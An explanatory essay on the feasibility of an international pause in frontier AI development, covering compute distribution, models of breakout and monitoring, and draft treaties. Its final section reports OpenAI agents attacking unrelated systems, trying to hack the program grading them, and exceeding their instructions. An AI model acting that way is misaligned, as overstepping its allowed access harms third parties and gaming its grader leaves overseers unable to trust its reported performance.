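Weak verification did more damage, but indirectly. The dispute over inspections kept the halt from becoming a treaty, and uncertainty about detecting tests gave Americans who wanted to resume testing a strong argument. In April 1961 the head of the CIA told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck. Pressure in Washington to resume then gave Khrushchev another reason to doubt that the halt would last. Some American officials suspected secret Soviet tests, but the moratorium ended when the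 Soviets resumed testing openly, which inspectors could not have prevented.

Rivalry explains more than the other causes. It accounts for the Soviet refusal to accept an American lead and for much of the dispute over inspections, and the Berlin crisis helps explain the timing. But the superpowers were still rivals in 1963, when they signed the test ban treaty. The treaty lasted because it let them keep competing through underground tests, and Burr and Montford conclude that it made nuclear arms easier to develop. Comparing the moratorium with the treaty can't show how much of the difference came from the treaty's design, since by 1963 both governments had also been through the Cuban missile crisis and had just completed large series of tests.

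An AI pause would share the moratorium's main weakness, because it would freeze the leader's advantage and leave countries that are behind no permitted way to catch up. Governments could follow the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by banning only what outsiders can detect, such as the largest training runs, and allowing smaller experiments. The treaty reduced fallout because the underground tests it allowed put far less radioactive material into the air. Smaller AI experiments, however, might still lead to a system that its developers could not control.

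## The governments that hold frontier AI compute in 2026

The governments that matter for an AI pause are harder to count than those that mattered for the nuclear test moratorium, which began when only three had ever exploded a nuclear bomb. A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train a model for a Chinese one, and the governments of all three countries have some claim to hold it.

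### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so customs records show where most of them go next. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate from such records that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

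China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of this total, and that Google alone owned about 25%. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

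Owners often rent their chips to others. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than a million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and both rented nearly all of it. The five developers with the most compute, which also include xAI and Google's and Meta's labs, are all American and probably used less than half of the world's total. Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, so either one or two governments have leading developers, depending on whether that lag matters.

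A government can also matter because it hosts a supplier that nobody can replace. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (closelooknet, 2026), an unsigned analysis, traces AI chip production through five places. American firms design the chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply over 90% of the light-sensitive coatings, Taiwan's TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips, and two South Korean firms make about 88% of the high-bandwidth memory. China may be a sixth, since it has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

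Suppliers can slow the growth of the stock of AI chips, but they can't switch off chips that already exist. Slowing that growth would still achieve a lot. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70% of the compute that will exist a year from now doesn't exist yet. One indispensable supplier could cut off most of that growth, whereas a halt to training requires the cooperation of every government with enough chips.

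### The effective number of holders

Economists summarise how concentrated a market is by working out how many equal firms would make it just as concentrated. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of compute that different governments hold, the effective number of holders is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If two governments each hold half the compute, N is 2. If one holds 90% and the other 10%, N is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. For the shares by location, N is 1/(0.72² + 0.10²), or about 1.9. This assumes the remaining 18% is spread across so many countries that the squares of their shares add almost nothing. If a single country held all 18%, N would be about 1.8.

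| Way of counting | Largest shares | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, by location of chips | United States 72%, China 10% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Countries, by nationality of owner | United States at least 71%, China 5% | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Companies, by ownership | Google 25%, Meta about 11% | 8 or 9 |
| Countries of the five developers with most compute | United States 100% | 1 |

The range in the second row is wide because about 24% of compute belongs to owners whose nationality is missing from the estimates. N is 1.1 if these owners are all American and 2.0 if they are spread across many other countries. The third row assumes that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have similar shares and that the remaining owners have small ones.

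Squaring the shares gives small holders almost no weight, so an effective number of 1.9 doesn't show that the group is smaller than the moratorium's three governments. N would still be 1.9 if China's 10% were split among a thousand small countries, although China is the country whose absence would most obviously defeat a pause.

The number of governments that could break a pause is more useful for judging it than the number that hold frontier compute. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the 2025 price they give, a thousand chips cost about $31 million, which most governments could afford.

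A frontier run is far larger. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest known run when Epoch AI compiled its figures. On the same assumptions, that run would occupy 145,000 H100s for 100 days. This is 0.7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the 18% of compute outside the United States and China could supply up to 24 other countries with that many each. The real number is smaller because some countries have much more than others. Even so, a country could have enough compute for a run of that size while barely affecting the effective number.

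### Smuggled chips, rented chips and private companies

China's holdings are the hardest to measure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. The count by owner also leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much AI compute has been smuggled into China in two ways. One starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An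 amount of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and would raise the share held by Chinese owners from just over 5% to 8% or 9%.

Trade figures also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. For a government trying to verify a pause, the uncertainty may matter more than the central estimate, because the two ends of the interval differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for nine simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

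Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower figure more likely. These chips add to what Chinese developers can do today, but they would be less useful in a breakout, because the owner or the owner's government could cut off access. In November 2026 the United States closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute overseas, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

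Two governments can hold the same chips. American companies are partners in a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, so either Washington or the Emirati government could shut it down to stop a forbidden training run. This makes a pause slightly safer than one would expect from just counting the governments that hold chips.

A government may also have less control over the chips on its territory than the shares suggest. Private companies own most of the chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities have a shrinking share of the largest systems. Epoch AI's category for Chinese owners includes private firms as well as any state bodies. Liu and Turobov warn in *AI supply chain country report* (2026) that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its production site is enough to establish government control.

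Governments still have considerable control over companies. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The smuggling cases show how that control can fail. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips and allege that most of the servers went to China. A government could sign a pause in good faith and fail to notice a breach by one of its own companies.

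### Why the group would grow during a pause

As the AI race continues, fewer countries can keep up. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 3.3-fold growth in the world's total capacity. If both trends continue, the number of frontier-scale runs the world's chips could carry out at once will fall by about a third each year.

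A pause would stop the frontier from moving. Better algorithms would then let more countries reach it, unless the pause also stopped research on algorithms. Suppose ten countries have stocks of 14 million, 2 million, 400,000, 200,000, 100,000, 60,000, 30,000, 15,000, 8,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents. A dangerous capability takes 145,000 of them for 100 days, and the compute it requires falls to a third of its previous level each year. (The stocks and the rate are assumptions.)

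| Years into the pause | Chips needed | Countries able, if stocks are frozen | Countries able, if stocks double yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 145,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 9 | 10 |

If compute stocks are frozen, the number of countries that could break the pause more than doubles in three years, to nine. The effective number of holders stays at 1.4 because each country's share is unchanged. If the compute needed to break the pause falls by only half each year, seven countries could do so after three years.

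The true rate is uncertain. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but those figures don't include the cost of training.

Actual stocks of compute are also likely to spread to more countries. In May 2025 Epoch AI listed planned sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India that it thought likely to go ahead, each with more than a million H100-equivalents. Each site would have more than enough compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If more of them build large data centres, the group of governments with frontier compute will grow faster.

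### How close a pause is to a weakest-link good

If one uncontrolled AI system would be enough for a catastrophe, a pause resembles a weakest-link good. But two dangerous programmes are worse than one, so a government that stops alone may reduce the risk. The size of the reduction depends on how dangerous each programme is.

Suppose two governments each run a programme that has probability q of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. If both continue, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)². If one stops, the chance is q, so stopping alone reduces it by q(1 − q).

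| Danger of each programme (q) | Risk if both continue | Risk if one stops | Share of the possible reduction from the first to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 9% |

The first government to stop would provide half of the reduction if contributions added up, but none of it if a pause were a weakest-link good. A pause is therefore close to a sum when each programme carries a modest risk, and close to a weakest link when each is very likely to end in disaster. People who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous have the most reason to want a pause, but on their view a pause that leaves out even one capable government achieves little.

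More programmes also make safety from catastrophe closer to a weakest-link good, which depends on whichever government does least to provide it. If five programmes each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 97%, and it falls only to 94% if one government stops. As the group grows, each government has less reason to stop first.

A pause that is close to a weakest-link good holds only if every holder complies. If each holder complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of holders. Independence means that whether one government complies is no evidence of whether another does. The table also shows the lowest and highest possible chances without assuming independence.

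| Holders | Independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 95% |

The figures are lowest if no two governments would ever break the pause in the same circumstances, because each added member then brings a new way for the pause to fail. They are highest if all the governments would break it in the same circumstances, such as after news that the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Governments are probably in between, since they follow the same scientific news but have separate elections and security crises.

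The length of the pause matters as much as the number of holders. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of complying in any one year, independently of other governments and other years. Two governments then have a 60% chance of keeping a pause for five years, and ten governments have the same chance of keeping one for a single year.

A government's reliability depends on its companies. If the United States has five leading developers and each complies with probability 0.99, the chance that all five comply is about 95%. Adding members to the agreement lowers the chance of full compliance by less if the new members are easier to hold to it. If two large holders each comply with probability 0.95 and eight small ones with probability 0.99, the chance that all ten comply is 83%, compared with 60% if all ten are at 0.95. Small holders could be this reliable while they depend on imported chips,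 because their suppliers could threaten to cut them off.

### Whether the United States would gain by pausing alone

The United States holds 72% of the chips, but Olson's test depends on benefit, and the American share of that is much smaller. The country has about 4% of the world's people and roughly a quarter of world income, so most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on others. A small share of the benefit can still be enough to pass the test if the harm avoided is large.

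Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and 50 by pausing alone. If the American programme and one rival programme each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an American pause lowers the risk from 19% to 10%. That reduction is worth 90, so the United States gains by pausing alone, and the group is privileged. If each programme's risk is 1%, the pause is worth only about 10, and the United States does better to continue.

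American developers are ahead, so for now the most dangerous systems are likely to be American, which strengthens the case that the group is privileged. If the American programme has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the Chinese one 5%, an American pause cuts the total risk from 24% to 5%, which is worth 190. It might also slow China, because Chinese companies would not have more capable American models to copy. In a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

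The United States could also combine a pause with tighter controls on chips. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, rather than 6 times. Such controls would reduce the danger from China's programme during the American pause.

However, a rival that is behind today can catch up during a long pause. If the Chinese programme's risk rises to 20% once it reaches the same capabilities, the American pause removes only the risk from American systems, and its value drops from 190 to 160. The calculation also treats the two programmes' risks as independent. If both countries use similar methods, a system that escapes its makers' control in one country might well do so in the other. If one programme would cause a catastrophe in exactly the same cases as the other, stopping alone would not lower the risk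 once the rival caught up.

A cost of 50 may also be far too low. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the United States has much more business to lose. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to 3% of American GDP, and much of it comes from American companies. The largest cost might be strategic. If the United States expected a pause to leave it at China's mercy, it might put the cost at several hundred, and it would then no longer gain by stopping alone.

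Even people who take the danger seriously often doubt that the United States could risk acting alone. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight export controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that the country can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. A full halt would require the United States to give up more than a slowdown would.

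The United States therefore probably doesn't make the group privileged for a long halt, though it might for a short one if it considers the danger high. This conclusion is sensitive to plausible changes in the estimated danger or the strategic loss from halting, whereas even large errors in the EPA's estimates would not have changed the conclusion about ozone.

The American share of chips is more useful for influencing other governments, but that influence may not last. If the United States lets Chinese firms rent its compute through American cloud companies, Rhodium Group expects the American lead over China to fall from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Even with strict controls, the lead would be only 5 times by 2030 if China made many more chips of its own.

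## Models and treaty drafts for a pause between AI powers

A lead in compute matters to an AI pause partly because it gives the leader time to react if a rival breaks the agreement. A model published in November 2026 calculates how much time the lead provides and whether that is enough to make an agreement worthwhile. Earlier models of AI races addressed the simpler question of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

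### Early models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does no harm. A team with full enmity regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, while a team with half enmity values it half as much as its own.

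The table gives the average chance of disaster if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Full enmity, capabilities unknown | Full enmity, capabilities known | Half enmity, capabilities unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% |

In the model, extra teams raise the risk because the winner is more likely to have a rival close behind. Risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, and between two teams the average lead is a third. Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams, since two teams with an enmity of one half take no risks.

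*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models cooperation instead of racing. It divides 100 AI researchers into groups of up to 20, such as laboratories, and each researcher decides whether to follow an ethical guideline that nobody enforces. A researcher who follows it gives up part of what they have, but if too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group risks a larger loss. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better. In the simulations, cooperation is more likely when groups are small, the sacrifice is small and the perceived risk of failure is high.

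In the model, small groups do better because each researcher's choice is more likely to be decisive. A choice is decisive only if the group would otherwise be exactly one person short of the number needed. Suppose half of a group must comply for it to succeed, and half of all researchers comply. The chance that one researcher's choice is decisive is then 38% in a group of four, 25% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty. If members would lose 80% of what they have if the group failed, giving up 15% to comply is worthwhile in the group of ten but not in the group of twenty. The model assumes that everyone who promises to comply does so, but governments could not assume this of each other.

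### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Governments considering a pause would want to check on each other and respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

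The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

In an invented example, the leader improves by 10 points a month and is 60 points ahead, a lead of six months. The follower keeps pace by gaining 8 points a month from diffusion and 2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower at first closes the gap by 10 points a month. Once the gap has halved, diffusion brings only 4 points a month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own 2. Gan's formula for the catch-up time, when the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, is

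T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. In the example, δ is 8/60 and u is 4, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

Gan's full model also has a catch-up time of 12 months, but this figure is an assumption. Like the six-month lag, it comes from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan used the two figures to infer that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

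A leader can slow down without losing its lead if it still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. In Gan's model, this takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute, because the follower's own research is slow and large cuts in research compute cause smaller cuts in speed. But a leader just ahead of the follower has almost no time to react. Some forms of pacing can also raise the danger. If the follower keeps racing, a limit on the monthly risk from the leader's AI raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader late in the period and lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage.

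### What a mutual pause would gain

During a mutual pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, which lowers the risk when development resumes. Gan's simulations give these chances of a global catastrophe:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
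| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The follower's participation makes little difference to a one-year pause, but it allows a longer one, because a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. The simulation therefore supports the idea that the leader might gain from a short pause even if it paused alone, which would make the pair a privileged group. However, the simulation does not account for the value of a year's lead to the leader, which could reverse the result.

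These figures also assume that the first country to finish the dangerous period can end the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to defend against the rival's. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% if both race. Most of the apparent benefit of a pause thus depends on what happens after it ends.

### The price of deterring a breakout

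Gan then asks whether each country would keep its word. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.

A secret breakout therefore yields 0.7 more than cooperating if it succeeds and 1.5 less if it fails. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive to break out, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from cooperating. At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to find a secret programme before the follower catches up, a period Gan calls the response window. Giving them a 32% chance of success in that time lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so both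 countries still gain from the pause.

With only six months to find the programme, inspectors would have to work twice as intensively, at a cost of 1.72. Neither country would accept that cost, because it would do better by racing. Cooperation fails if inspectors have less than about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks because the two countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same doubling time for the compute used in frontier training over the past decade, and the world's total stock has grown almost as fast. A follower that breaks out after a year of pausing has four times the compute it had when the pause began, so it reaches the leader's frozen position sooner.

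| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost to each country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on the countries can't sustain the agreement voluntarily. The capability gap between them has not changed, so officials who watched only the gap would miss the problem. In this model, freezing the stock of chips as well as AI capabilities would keep a voluntary agreement sustainable.

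Small changes in the inputs move the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the planned length of the pause sets the limit. The pause is planned to last 36 months, so a secret programme started after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

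Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the other payoffs and the monitoring cost are also illustrative. These values also reflect milder dangers than those in the simulations. If the game uses the simulated risks, a race at the start of the pause is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause gains so little that cooperation is worthwhile only through month 0.1. The model gives good reason to expect the response window to shrink, but its dates are not forecasts.

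It also sets a low standard for security. At the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. A government that doubts its rival will respond to incentives may therefore refuse an agreement that would deter cheating in theory.

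### Why near-equals have less time

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not begin a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could if that cost were halved.

If two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the country that cheats ahead, so the response window depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation can't start if six months' progress is enough for a decisive lead, but if twelve months' progress is needed, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4.

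Equality makes a treaty easier to accept in other respects, since neither side would have to stay behind, as the Soviet Union did under the nuclear test moratorium. But an agreement that lets the follower catch up would leave both sides less time to respond to a breakout.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends such an agreement and calls it Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pace AI development until 2035, pause it at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass.

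Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a plan in which the two governments take joint control of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They set a shared limit on AI capability and raise it together. Companies continue to train and sell models below the limit.

The plan's supporters expect monitoring to be cheap. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperation on the first day. If Kokotajlo is right, a pause could last far longer than 18.9 months.

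But the expense may be a smaller problem than the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets. Gan leaves this risk out of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks research done now could reduce both the expense and the security concerns.

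Plan A also expects a secret programme to be much slower. It estimates that one using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, a cheat runs its entire programme until someone notices. Data centre inspections could therefore have a benefit that the model leaves out, because they could force a cheat to rely on the few chips it can hide. In the invented example above, cutting the follower's own research from 2 points a month to 0.2 raises its catch-up time from 12 months to about 28. The project's researchers still disagree about secret programmes, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their estimates as substantially uncertain.

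Plan A deliberately lets compute grow, because safer methods of building AI may need more of it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its authors, calls the added compute "dry tinder" that would speed up a race if the agreement failed. The scenario therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips there before the rival across the border could seize them, which would return both countries to roughly where they started. This addresses Gan's problem of growing compute only if both governments would destroy such expensive machines, and an American president might also find it hard to justify having put them in Mongolia.

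That post puts the chance that a secret project would overtake the agreement at about 20%. It also cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. On these estimates, governments openly abandoning a deal is a bigger danger than cheating, as it was in the moratorium of 1958–61.

### The 2025 draft agreement and Finke's exit rules

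The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, aims to stop AI progress for as long as safety research needs, possibly for decades. It also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. Without this ban, ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. The draft allows existing chips to stay in use under supervision. Scher and colleagues recognise that this would let a country break out of the treaty faster than if it had to rebuild its chips and factories, which might take a decade or more.

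The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which could later admit others. The goal is for every country to join, and countries that refuse would be unable to buy AI chips. Members could impose sanctions on an outsider that was working towards superintelligence and, if these failed, take stronger measures to disrupt its programme. A related draft treaty offers chips as an incentive. Its Article VI lets members make and own monitored chips without other states acting against them, and suggests that members could also stop renting computing power to outsiders. Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous projects in other countries but does not require it, so a government could free-ride on this work.

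Neither Plan A nor the 2025 draft specifies exactly when its restrictions should end. Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most instead say how a member may leave. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

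Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, more than thirty governments in total. If all of them had to approve the conditions, any one of them could block a safe way out of the agreement. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead, much as the 2025 draft limits the number of governments needed to amend it.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. In Gan's example, however, if members had to wait four months before responding to a breakout, cooperation would be worthwhile only until about month 4. A treaty with this rule would also need to let members respond immediately if another member cheated.

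| | Plan A | 2025 draft agreement | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | United States and China first, then other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making chips | United States and China lead, and all countries eventually join | NATO members and China |
| Limit | A shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time | Size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Size of training runs, which may rise later |
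| Outsiders | Offers of AI, data centres and wealth in return for following the rules | No AI chips, then sanctions and disruption | Pressure to join, with a right for members to withdraw if an outsider catches up |
| Length | About a decade, including a five-year pause | Possibly decades | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

### What a third power would change

The three proposals differ on how much other countries matter. Astral Codex Ten calls their participation in Plan A "not strictly necessary", arguing that no other country can do much with AI. Plan A nevertheless recommends a deal among all major world powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues think a halt by the two leading powers alone would soon fail. Finke includes a right to withdraw largely because an outside country might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

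*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other middle powers could pool enough compute to build frontier models within a few years, but would need much more investment to keep up as the frontier advanced. During a pause the frontier would not advance, so keeping up would take less investment.

Gan models only two countries, but the simple catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how long a third would need. Suppose the third country is 120 points behind, twice as far as the follower, and its own research adds only half a point a month. It would reach the paused frontier in about 26 months if it benefited from diffusion at the follower's rate, or in about 42 months at half that rate. Both times would be shorter if its stock of chips grew.

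Plan A would make most AI research public so that outsiders could check it and rivals would have less to gain from secrecy, but secret projects could also use that research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that they could use 38% of all progress under this policy, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. A third power outside the agreement could read the same publications. Secrecy would slow that power down, but would also make it harder for the United States and China to reassure each other.

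Bringing the third power into the agreement removes this danger but adds another government to monitor. If three equal members each insist on doing their own inspections, each has two rivals to inspect instead of one. That doubles the cost per member, which in Gan's example is enough to rule out cooperation from the start. A joint inspectorate would avoid the increase, since three governments would share the cost of inspecting three programmes, but they would have to trust inspectors they didn't control.

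The number of governments that need to join also depends on how long the pause lasts. If the next closest country needs 26 months to reach the frontier, the United States and China could pause for a year without it. For the five-year pause in Plan A, they would need that country to agree or some way to keep it from catching up.

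## Attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

No government had adopted anything like Plan A or the draft treaties by early December 2026. But during the year, AI company employees asked for a way to slow down, two leading companies delayed training on their own, and the American and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks. Very few actors were involved, so these attempts test whether a small group, or even one willing actor, is enough to slow frontier AI.

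### The staff letter and OpenAI's pauses

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It said the world lacked the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but it did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories wanted the option of buying time because the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research.

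The signers gave up little by signing the letter, and people who did not sign would benefit just as much from any tools that resulted. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, so that each would know the others knew it too. This could help if the companies are in an assurance game, but employees can't commit their employers to coordinating. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, though the letter did not ask them to.

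A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI start-up Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. OpenAI halted development in July after the attack became public, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety.

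OpenAI had resumed training new models by late September, when it paused a second time. It had just disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said that it would resume training once it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

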